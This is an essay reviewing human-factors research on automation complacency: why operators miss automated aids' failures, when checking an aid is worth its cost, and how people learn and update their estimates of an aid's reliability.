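*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people's performance with and without an aid on the same events, and concludes that omission errors come from having an aid rather than from a general tendency to be complacent. People did modestly better with the aid on the events that it handled correctly. The aid may therefore have changed when people looked at the instruments, since a person who waits for a prompt before looking will do well whenever the prompt comes.

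The error counts don't fully support that explanation, because a missed event doesn't show where the person was looking. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that, with alerting systems in general, several mechanisms can lead people to miss an event when the system stays silent. They argue that calling all of these mechanisms "over-reliance" encourages employers to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of the causes.

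### Looking without noticing

Eye-tracking can distinguish people who did not look from people who looked but missed the problem. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, the air traffic controllers who missed the conflict that their aid had failed to report had made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the radar display than those who caught it. This would be expected if they missed the conflict because they had not checked. But noticing the conflict could also explain part of the difference, since a controller who has noticed something odd is likely to keep looking at it.

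People can miss failures even when the gauges are where they are already looking, which suggests that looking elsewhere is not the only cause. When Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the display that people were using for another task, people still missed failures. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found something similar in a flight simulator, where pilots looked at the indicator showing which mode the automation was in and still made mistakes about the mode.

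The most detailed evidence comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students for several hours to run the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm signaled a fault, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen did this by themselves, and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. Those with the aid could verify its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which opened for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to tell whether the aid was right. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

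The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who had no aid identified the same fault correctly. Yet the students were still checking. Over the three blocks with the aid, they stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, and continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong.

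Manzey and colleagues suggested that these 11 students had checked the readings without paying attention to what they saw, much as people can look straight at an unexpected object and fail to see it. They ruled out poor understanding, because the students were well trained and the readings unmistakably contradicted the aid. Ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain the students' behavior either.

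The time people spent looking provides some support for this. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while people who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Slowing down was probably a result of noticing the contradiction, so it doesn't show that the others had looked too briefly. The times from before the failure are more telling. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was still right, so these times could not have been used to predict who would miss the failure.

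In a second experiment, the researchers gave 88 engineering students the aid, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

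Inattention is a reasonable explanation for these answers, but a mistake of memory would also fit. The students had accepted the diagnosis when they were questioned, and they may have filled in the reading that went with it. Only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering, so the errors were not just ordinary forgetting. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar mistake among professional pilots, who tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there when they described how they had made their decisions in a simulator.

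Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The numbers are small, and in two earlier studies with the same kind of simulation, most people who followed wrong advice had failed to check it properly. The share of mistakes made despite checking may depend on how firmly the experimenters tell people to check. A firm instruction makes people open the readings, so those who still make mistakes will more often be people who looked at the readings and did not notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

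An audit that counted operators' checks against a fixed standard would therefore have passed those 16 people on the one case where it mattered. An auditor can tell from such a count that someone did not look, but not whether someone who looked was paying attention.

### Trust, checking and detection in the same people

Schuler recorded trust, checking and correct decisions in the same people, which few researchers have done. But his systems' overall reliability only ranged from 62% to 70%, and he compared group averages rather than testing whether the people who checked less because their system was better also missed more of its failures. His meta-analysis did not cover detection. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran experiments that traced individual mistakes back to individual checks, but they did not vary the aid's reliability.

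The place of trust in the chain is more doubtful than the place of checking. Schuler's participants rated their trust after every trial, and on average their ratings hardly changed during the session, although they were checking less and less. They may simply have learned that they could score more points by staying on the joystick task. (Averages can also conceal individuals whose trust rose and others whose trust fell.)

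In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start, and the researchers followed some of them through another 20 diagnoses, all correct. Their trust fell sharply and took most of that time to recover, but they continued to open almost all the essential readings, even after it recovered. The first failure may have made checking a habit that no longer depended on their trust in the aid.

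That early failure is the closest any of these experiments came to changing people's checking without changing the system. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. When the aid went wrong at the end, two of the 44 students with an early failure accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without one. More checking went with fewer mistakes, but a difference of about five percentage points in checking seems too small to explain all of the difference in mistakes. The early failure may also have made people pay more attention to the readings they opened.

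An experimenter could measure how much of reliability's effect is due to changes in checking by giving people systems of different reliability and opening the raw information for them in every case, so that everybody looked equally often. If people still missed a larger share of the more reliable system's failures, something other than a lack of checking would have to explain the difference. Duley and colleagues partly did this by putting the gauges in front of people, but that did not ensure that people read them.

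## How much checking is worth doing?

Checking takes time, and most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong, so an operator who checks less may be using his time well. The psychologist Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. They argued that even an operator who divides his attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because he can't look at everything at once. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that he was complacent. To show that, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking for the task and find that the operator checked less often. Moray used the word "sceptical" for people who check more often than the best rate.

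They also complained that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in the system's design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

A missed failure does the same damage however sensibly the operator divided his attention, so someone deciding whether a system is safe needs to know how many failures get through. But that doesn't justify calling the operator complacent, and how well operators divide their attention still matters for choosing a remedy. If they already check at the best rate and too many failures get through, urging them to be more vigilant will only take time from their other work. The employer would have to make checks easier or give the operators less to do.

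### An attempt to find the best rate

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the standard Moray had asked for by calculating how often a person should look at the gauges, the joystick task and the fuel. They already had eye-tracking records of 24 people from their 2004 repeat of the 1993 flight simulation.

The researchers assumed that people could look at one task per second, so looking at the gauges meant not looking at another task. They scored each task from 0, for perfect performance, to 1, for complete failure. For the gauges, the score was the share of automation failures that the person missed. The best strategy was the one with the lowest total score. To find out how the scores depended on how often people looked, the researchers ran a pilot study in which people looked at a single task at fixed intervals, paced by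 a metronome.

The optimum was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These figures were almost identical whether the software corrected 87.5% or 56.25% of faults. People who had the 87.5% software throughout looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups did. Their monitoring also fell significantly short of the optimum, which made them complacent by Moray's definition.

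Their monitoring got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people spend longer with a reliable system. The later improvement is evidence against that account of how complacency develops, but these people still looked too little for a good part of the experiment. Their detection rate also stayed low after their monitoring recovered, so too little looking can't fully explain what they missed.

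The best rate of checking is the same for both systems because the researchers weighted missed failures by the share missed in each block. Missing both failures with the better software counted as heavily as missing all seven with the worse software. Failures came at random and lasted ten seconds, so catching a given share of them took the same rate of looking however many there were. If every missed failure had counted equally, looking at the gauges would have been worth only two sevenths as much with the better software, and the best rate for that software would have been lower.

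A person who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds checks them about 140 times in ten minutes to find two failures. Bagheri and Jamieson pointed out that somebody looking that often would catch almost all the faults without software, and they asked whether the task was worth automating. The same question applies to any system whose output takes as much effort to check as doing the work by hand.

### When a check pays for itself

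A rule for checking should take account of how often the system fails. Let *p* be the chance that the system has made an error in a given case, *q* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss that finding it averts, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, a check saves *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a clerk supervises software that copies figures from invoices. Comparing an entry with the invoice takes one minute and reveals 80% of errors, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking saves time overall if the error rate is above 1 / (0.8 × 60), or about 2.1%. If the software gets 1% of entries wrong, a one-minute check saves less than half a minute of correction on average. It would be worthwhile only if an error took more than 1 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 125 minutes to fix. Quicker checks lower the threshold, as do errors that take longer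 to fix. If a check took 20 seconds, it would save time at any error rate above about 0.7%.

People can skip a worthwhile check for different reasons. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, wanted investigators to stop using the label "complacency" and ask whether the person had failed to perceive a risk or had perceived it and accepted it. A clerk who fails to perceive the risk underestimates *p* or *L*, while one who accepts it knows both and would still rather not spend the minute. The second clerk may be right from his own point of view, because he spends the minute and somebody else bears the loss from an error. The optimal rate of checking therefore depends on whose interests are counted, and may differ for the clerk, his employer and the customer.

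### Catching a smaller share of fewer failures

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. If it is 90% reliable, it fails in 1,000 of them, and an operator who catches 80% of the failures misses 200. If it is 99% reliable, it fails in 100, and an operator who catches only 33% misses 67. These detection rates are invented, but the drop between them is steeper than the one Onnasch and colleagues measured between their worst and best alarms, from 75% to 51%. The operator of the more reliable system misses a much larger share of the failures, but only a third as many in total. Even if he checked nothing, he would miss 100, half as many as the other operator.

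The table applies the clerk's figures to these cases, with one minute spent on each check and 60 minutes lost to each failure that gets through. If a check has an 80% chance of detecting a failure, catching 33% of failures requires checking about 41% of cases, chosen at random.

| Reliability | Cases checked | Minutes spent checking | Failures that get through | Minutes lost to failures | Total minutes |
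|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | all | 10,000 | 200 | 12,000 | 22,000 |
| 99% | all | 10,000 | 20 | 1,200 | 11,200 |
| 99% | 41% | 4,125 | 67 | 4,020 | 8,145 |
| 99% | none | 0 | 100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The operator who catches 33% of failures would look careless in an experiment on complacency. By the rule, he checks too much, because he would save more than 2,000 minutes by not checking at all. If each failure wasted ten hours instead of one, he would be checking far too little, because he would lose about 44,000 minutes in total, compared with 22,000 if he checked everything. His detection rate is the same in both situations, so we can't tell from it alone whether he is complacent.

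The harm from undetected failures is the number of cases, times the failure rate, times the share of failures the operator misses, times the loss from each. A better system lowers the failure rate but tends to raise the share missed. In the example, the better system would do more harm than the worse one only if the number of cases multiplied by the loss from each roughly tripled. That could easily happen, because people have reason to give a more reliable system more work and more important work. With 30,000 cases instead of 10,000, the operator would miss 201 of the 99% system's failures. If the employer doubled both the number of cases and the loss from each failure, the harm would be a third greater than with the 90% system.

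Small improvements in reliability are also less safe than large ones. A system that is 95% reliable fails 500 times in 10,000 cases. If its operator caught only 33% of those failures, 335 would get through, more than the 200 that got through with the 90% system. The operator would have to catch more than 60% of failures for the improvement to reduce the number that get through.

### What the rule leaves out

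The rule assumes that cases are independent and the odds are known. Real failures often have a common cause, which can make checking less useful or more useful than the rule suggests. Checking is less useful when the check shares the system's fault. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty shared it, so *q* was close to zero however carefully the officers made them.

Checking is more useful when failures come in runs. Suppose the 100 failures of the 99% system occur one after another, because something has broken, and the clerk checks every twentieth case. His 500 checks take 500 minutes. On average, about 15 failures get through before he finds one and stops using the software, and those failures add another 900 minutes. The total is 1,400 minutes, against 6,000 if he never checks. If the same 100 failures were scattered at random, his 500 checks would find only about four of them and wouldn't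 be worth making.

In the first case, a check is valuable mostly because it can show that the system's reliability has changed. The rule leaves this out because it takes *p* as known. A clerk who stops checking after correctly working out that 1% of entries are wrong has no way of finding out when the figure becomes 100%. This is a good argument for spot-checking even systems that operators have good reason to trust, and it is strongest where a breakdown would be hard to notice without a check.

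Catastrophic losses can justify checking against very small risks. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. Suppose that as the ship neared land, there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the GPS position was wrong and would cause her to run aground. If comparing it with the Loran-C position had an 80% chance of preventing the accident, the comparison would have been worth $5.60, which is probably more than a minute of an officer's time is worth. The rule works here, but only if the person using it puts in roughly the right numbers. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million chance from experience with a single ship, and an officer who has never seen the GPS fail may feel that the chance is zero. The rule also counts only average losses. A company that one accident would bankrupt has reason to spend more on preventing it than the average loss would justify, and time saved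 elsewhere can't make up for a loss of life.

Aerossurance describes a near miss in May 2015 involving a team of railway track workers near Doncaster in England. They had walked back from their site before lunch without arranging for trains to stop, and nothing had happened, so they assumed that they could do the same after lunch. They agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. Precautions against a rare disaster nearly always turn out to have been unnecessary on the day. No automated system was involved, but an operator who takes a run of correct outputs as proof that he need not check is reasoning as the workers did.

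### When a poor aid is worse than none

A system can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis estimated this threshold at about 70% reliability, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite it as 70% to 75%. But the 70% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 97%. That is too wide to justify approving an aid because it is 75% reliable or rejecting one because it is 65% reliable.

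A reliability of 70% also doesn't mean the same thing for every system. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, drew on the same kind of research when it looked for an accuracy standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. It noted that the software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis. The least reliable alarm that Onnasch and colleagues tested, at 68.75%, falls just below 70%, yet people did better with it than without it. They could see the gauges, so they could find some of the faults it missed. The alarm also never went off falsely, and if the researchers had counted every moment when it was correctly silent, its reliability would have been close to 100%.

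An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if operators can check it against the raw information, because they can use it to decide where to look. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases contain a dangerous event, and that a system raises an alarm in 18 of those and in 353 harmless cases. The system classifies only 64.5% of cases correctly, and fewer than one in twenty of its alarms are true. But an operator who checks all 371 alarms, with checks that always reveal the truth, will find 18 of the 20 events. Checking 371 cases at random would find about seven on average.

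In principle, then, a poor aid should do little harm to people who have the raw information and know how poor the aid is, because they can ignore it. But Zhang and colleagues note that people often keep relying on a flawed aid to save effort for other tasks. In their experiment, students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, either alone or with advice from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. The 50% aid was no better than tossing a coin, and the students could see the shape on the screen, but they still took longer to reach the right answer with that aid than without one. The 82% aid did not make them significantly faster or slower than working alone.

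These results come from 32 students. The researchers excluded four others who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid gave bad advice, reasoning that they had not engaged with the task. That may be true, but someone who can't tell two shapes apart and sensibly follows an aid that is right 82% of the time would produce the same pattern. Excluding such people probably made the participants look more independent of the aid than they were.

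People also make too little use of good aids. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave its own judgement and how certain it was. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the cases. The researchers compared participants' performance with several models of combining two sources of information, ranging from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. Participants' performance was close to that of the least efficient models, and they were much worse at combining their judgement with the aid's than pairs of people were at combining theirs with each other's. Checking a good system against one's own poorer judgement can therefore introduce mistakes, which the simple rule leaves out because it is based on the assumption that a check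 can only find errors.

### Following, ignoring or checking

An operator who hears an alarm can follow it, ignore it or check it. Schuler worked out an optimal strategy that, unlike those for operators who have to choose blind, allows for the possibility of checking. A simple version of such a strategy needs only four quantities. Let *v* be the share of alarms that are true, *M* the loss from ignoring a true alarm, *F* the loss from acting on a false one, and *c* the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. The average cost of each response is then:

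- following the alarm: (1 − *v*) × *F*
- ignoring it: *v* × *M*
- checking it: *c*

Checking alarms minimizes the expected loss when *v*, the share of alarms that are true, lies between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*F*, where *c*, *M* and *F* are the losses from a check, a missed event and a needless response. If a check takes one minute, a missed event loses 60 minutes and a needless response loses ten, the operator should check whenever between 1.7% and 90% of alarms are true. Below that range he should ignore them, and above it he should respond without checking. Ignoring alarms looks like negligence, but it can be the right response to a system that unreliable.

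A check saves the most when following an alarm and ignoring it carry the same expected loss. This happens when *v*, the chance that the alarm is true, equals *F* / (*M* + *F*), where *M* is the loss from a missed event and *F* is the loss from a needless response. If the two losses are equal, *v* is 50% at that point. Manzey and colleagues expected checking to peak there, but it peaked at 30%. A peak at 30% is optimal for people who consider a missed event a little more than twice as bad as a needless response, so the participants' checking may have been more rational than the predicted pattern.

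The same reasoning applies when the system is silent, except that *v* is now the share of silences in which the system has missed an event. In the earlier example of a 90% reliable system, that share is one in 442, so checking silences is worthwhile only if missing an event is more than 442 times as bad as having to make one check.

Schuler found that people moved towards his optimal strategy as his experiment went on, though he cautioned that the strategy needs more testing. This is weak evidence that people were working out what was best. Checking fell in all five conditions, and if people began by checking too much, boredom would also have brought them closer to the optimum. His later analyses are somewhat better evidence. He concluded from them that people had strategically accepted a loss of accuracy so they could give more attention to the joystick task and improve their performance.

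Designers can make the operator's choice easier by deciding which mistakes a system makes. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms, because systems that miss events appear to be harmful. In their research, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. This may be because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary check, whereas finding a missed event requires checking while the system is silent, which may not be worth the effort. If a designer accepts so many false alarms that the share of true alarms falls below *c*/*M*, the operator's best response is to ignore the alarms.

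## How do people form their idea of how reliable a system is?

To judge how much checking is worthwhile, an operator needs to estimate how often the system fails. A manufacturer may quote a figure, but it may not hold for the operator's own cases, and it goes out of date if the system changes. Operators mostly have to learn from experience, by seeing the system's outputs and sometimes finding out whether they were right. People who find out every time learn slowly and often underestimate the system's reliability, while those who find out only when they check can greatly overestimate it.

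### Learning one case at a time

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, recorded people's estimates of reliability after every case, as they did in a companion experiment published in 2023. Students sorted ships on a map into six types by following a set of rules. After choosing a type, they saw an automated recommendation, which they could accept or reject, and then the right answer. They then moved a slider to estimate how likely the automation was to classify the next ship correctly.

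In the 2023 experiment, the automation was right on 90% of the first 40 ships for half of the students and on 60% for the other half. It was then right on 75% of the next 80 ships for everyone. In the 2022 experiments, reliability either switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Nobody warned the students about the changes.

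On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The latest outcome strongly affected the next estimate. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates afterwards, even when the automation had become highly reliable again.

### Which learning rule fits

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, took the estimates of 240 students from these experiments and tested which of several learning rules would produce them. The simplest rule is to count. In the Bayesian version, a person starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen *a* correct outputs and *b* wrong ones, and after *n* cases, of which *k* were correct, his estimate is

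(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Every case counts equally toward the estimate of reliability, however long ago it happened, so new cases change the estimate less and less as they accumulate. For someone who has seen 900 correct outputs in 1,000, another failure lowers the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Under the delta rule, a person instead corrects the last estimate by a fixed share of the error in it:

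new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. Older cases count less. With a learning rate of 0.03, a case from 23 cases ago counts half as much as the latest one.

The "two-kernel" delta rule combines two estimates of a system's reliability, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. A person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the system has changed, and then he reports the fast one. For students whose automation started at 95% reliability, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate was 0.35 and the average threshold was 30 points. With these values, if both estimates start at 90%, one failure lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%, so the person reports 87%. A second failure in a row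 lowers them to 85% and 38%, so he reports 38%. One correct output then raises the fast estimate to 60%, close enough to the slow one that he reports 85% again.

Strickland and colleagues also tested these rules:

| Rule | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| Sampling by recency | One remembered case, more often a recent one |
| Last or average | Either the latest case or the average of all cases |
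| Contingent sampling | What happened after earlier runs that matched the last few cases |
| "If it ain't broke" | The cases since the last time the person decided that the system had changed |
| No updating | A fixed belief |

The two-kernel rule did best in seven of the eight conditions on a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It lost in the eighth because of one student with unusual answers. An ordinary delta rule could not reproduce both the jumps after each outcome and the slow drift towards the true reliability. The Bayesian rule did poorly because it does not allow for the jumps.

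The students did not all learn in the same way. Among those for whom one rule clearly fit best, that rule was the two-kernel rule for between 17% and 48%, depending on the condition. When reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%, 47% of the students were best described as not updating at all. People also may not actually use the rule that fits best. Fallon and Jefferson modeled a task in which people could get automated help with a visual search from a drone. Their model relies on memories of past cases, and its internal estimate of reliability also mirrored people's ratings.

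If operators do weight recent cases heavily, they can still change their minds about a system after years of good service. After a record like the Royal Majesty's, a Bayesian operator would have needed to see a great many failures to change his mind, while one who learned by the two-kernel rule would have needed to see only a few. But these students classified at most 160 ships, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts with long experience may come closer to the "if it ain't broke" rule and reconsider only after something notable happens. The students also had no other task, and the paper suggests that busy operators may stop tracking the system and fall back on their last estimate.

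Describing people as having a single estimate of a system's reliability is also a simplification. In Schuler's experiments, people adapted separately to alarms and to silences, depending on how often each was correct.

### First failures and lost trust

None of these rules treats a system's first failure as special, but there is some evidence for a first-failure effect. In the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis at the end. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

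The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that one failure is not enough to put people on guard. If it were, people who used software with constant reliability should have improved quickly, but they went on missing most of its failures. However, the faults they missed cleared by themselves, so they may not have known that the software had failed, and they could not learn from failures they didn't know about.

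People trust a system less when they find out that it has failed. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants' trust grew as they worked with the plant, dropped when faults occurred and then recovered fairly soon. The students who saw the space capsule's aid fail at the start, however, needed most of the next 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust.

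*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that an aid's failures changed participants' trust in it more than its successes did. The 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, they picked out an image they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and then made a final choice.

Even a learner with no bias against machines would lower his estimate of a reliable system more after a failure than he would raise it after a success. Under the delta rule, an estimate changes in proportion to its error. Someone who thinks that a system is 90% reliable is wrong by 90 points when it fails and by only 10 points when it succeeds, so a failure moves the estimate nine times as far. With a learning rate of 0.03, he needs eight successes in a row after a failure to return to his earlier estimate. To show a bias, an experimenter would have to find that failures affect the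 estimate more, relative to successes, than the delta rule predicts.

### Why people underestimate imperfect aids

Zhang and colleagues review several experiments in which people underestimated the reliability of an imperfect aid. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found this even among people they had told how reliable the aid was. One explanation is that people have a "perfect automation schema", meaning they expect a machine never to make mistakes, so each mistake stands out and they give it too much weight.

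The ship experiments don't fit this explanation well. Someone who expected perfection would start close to 100%, but Strickland and colleagues estimated average starting beliefs of 58% to 84%, depending on the condition. A low start and slow learning would be enough to produce underestimates. For example, if a person with a learning rate of 0.03 starts at 70% and uses a system that is 95% reliable, his estimate after 40 cases will average about 88%. That is still seven points too low, although he hasn't overreacted to anything.

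The way experimenters ask for estimates may add to the effect. The slider in the ship experiments reset to 50% before every estimate, which could have pulled the answers towards the middle. An estimate of a 95% reliable system can also be much too low but at most five points too high, so careless answers lower the average.

Some studies find that people do learn roughly how reliable a system is. Yu et al. (2019) varied the performance of a simple decision aid and found that people's trust started at different levels but came to approximate the aid's accuracy over repeated interactions. In a simulated X-ray screening experiment, also reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, Pop and colleagues found that people adjusted their estimates when the aid's accuracy changed, and that those who had expected a lot from the aid were more sensitive to the change.

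People's behaviour shows a similar shortfall. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic aids shows that people depend more on more reliable aids, but by less than the added reliability would justify. The gap between how much people depend on an aid and how much they should therefore widens as aids improve. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that people trust good systems too much. The experiments on complacency mostly gave people a second task and made checking take effort, whereas a person with one task and the evidence in front of him has little reason to defer to a machine.

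### The feedback problem

In most experiments on how people learn about reliability, participants see the right answer after every case. At work, an operator often learns that the system has failed only if he checks. If he checks less, he finds fewer failures, which gives him less reason to check.

Suppose a system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and an operator checks 100 of 1,000. He will find about five errors. If he remembers that he found five errors in 100 checks, his estimate will be right, but if he remembers only that he found five errors in 1,000 outputs, he will think the system is 99.5% reliable. If he then checks half as many, he will find two or three errors in the next 1,000 outputs, and the system will seem to have improved.

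Even an operator who counts properly needs a lot of checks. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the errors are independent and a check always reveals the truth, the chance that *n* checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, he needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The last column of the table shows how many outputs would go by if he checked one in every 20.

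| Error rate | Checks needed | Outputs that go by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

An operator who checks five of a system's 100 daily outputs would need about 60 working days, or 300 checks, to be fairly sure of seeing at least one error if the system is 99% reliable. If the checks catch only 80% of errors, the operator would need 373 checks to be equally sure at that 1% error rate, and 74 at a 5% error rate.

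A short run without errors is weak evidence that a system is reliable. By the same formula, someone who has checked 20 outputs and found no errors can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an error rate of nearly 14%. Most people would probably take 20 correct outputs in a row as stronger evidence than that.

Distrust can reinforce itself in a similar way. An operator who switches a system off after a bad start will not see it do well later, so nothing corrects his low opinion. Organisational researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's example of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

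Differences in feedback may explain why experiments find that people underestimate aids, while accident investigators suspect that crews overestimated them. Participants who see every error an aid makes can't mistake its failures for successes. The Royal Majesty's officers did not regularly compare the GPS with Loran-C, so they could have counted the GPS's failures as successes.

When feedback is scarce, people may hardly distinguish a good system from a poor one. Lu and Yin studied how people rely on AI models under such conditions, and *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reanalysed one of their experiments. In it, 466 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Workers agreed with the model in 64% of cases when it was right half the time, and in 66% when it was right 80% of the time.

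### Noticing that a system has got worse

An operator may know roughly how reliable a system used to be but not notice that it has deteriorated. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, people first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 screens. They then inspected 100 more, checking each of the aid's answers, and pressed a button if they decided it had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without any signal.

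The researchers fitted curves to the reports and calculated how large a loss would have to be before there was a 50% chance that somebody had reported it:

| Screens inspected | Loss needed, from 75% | Loss needed, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

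The values above 10 points are extrapolations, since no aid lost that much. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 screens, where the better aid had to lose more before people reported a decline.

False reports complicate reading this as another case of people failing to notice a reliable system's faults. The fitted curves imply that after 100 screens, about 31% of people would report a decline in the 75% aid when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. With a real loss of five points, the figures are about 68% and 55%. The loss therefore added 37 percentage points to reports about the 75% aid and 46 to reports about the 90% aid. People were, if anything, better at telling when the 90% aid had declined, but they were more reluctant to report it.

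People whose aid fell from 90% to 85% reliability also had stronger evidence of a decline than those whose aid fell from 75% to 70%. Their aid's errors rose by half, from 10 to 15 per 100 screens, while the other group's rose by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. Tan and colleagues interpret the reluctance to report a decline as a more cautious standard for reporting, which people adopt because they expect a good aid to stay good and attribute early errors to chance. Whether this caution is a mistake depends on how harmful a missed decline is compared with a false report.

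The conditions favoured the participants. They knew that the aid might get worse, their job was to report it if it did, and they checked every answer. An operator who checked one output in ten would need 1,000 outputs to see as much evidence as they saw in 100, and would have to remember it for longer.

### Carrying a belief from one task to another

People now use the same AI system for very different tasks, and it may do some well and others badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined whether people estimate an AI's reliability separately for each task. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time when judging grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question,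 participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

People who ended one task with a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy also started the next with a higher estimate, by about three points for every ten. For example, someone who finished a task believing that the AI was 40% accurate would start the next with an estimate about 12 points lower than someone who finished believing it was 80% accurate, although both were about to use the same AI on the same questions.

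Some such carry-over seems reasonable, because before the first answer a user has little else to go on, and a system that does well at one job may well be better than average at another. Biswas and colleagues therefore seem too strict in counting any carry-over as a departure from rationality. The risk is that people are slow to correct the belief afterwards. At the start of each task, the researchers asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. From these replies, the researchers worked out how far a Bayesian with the same starting belief would move after each real answer. People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own replies implied.

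Some of the initial belief had nothing to do with the system. Before seeing any answers, people who said they generally trusted automation expected the AI to be more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each point of trust on a five-point scale. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly also expected higher accuracy.

People's odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when they believed it was ten points more accurate, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was ten points higher. Hutchinson and colleagues had similarly found in the ship task that students accepted more advice when they thought the automation was more reliable than they were. But after a period of low reliability, the students' acceptance of advice no longer matched their estimates as closely, so belief can't be the only thing that determines what people do.

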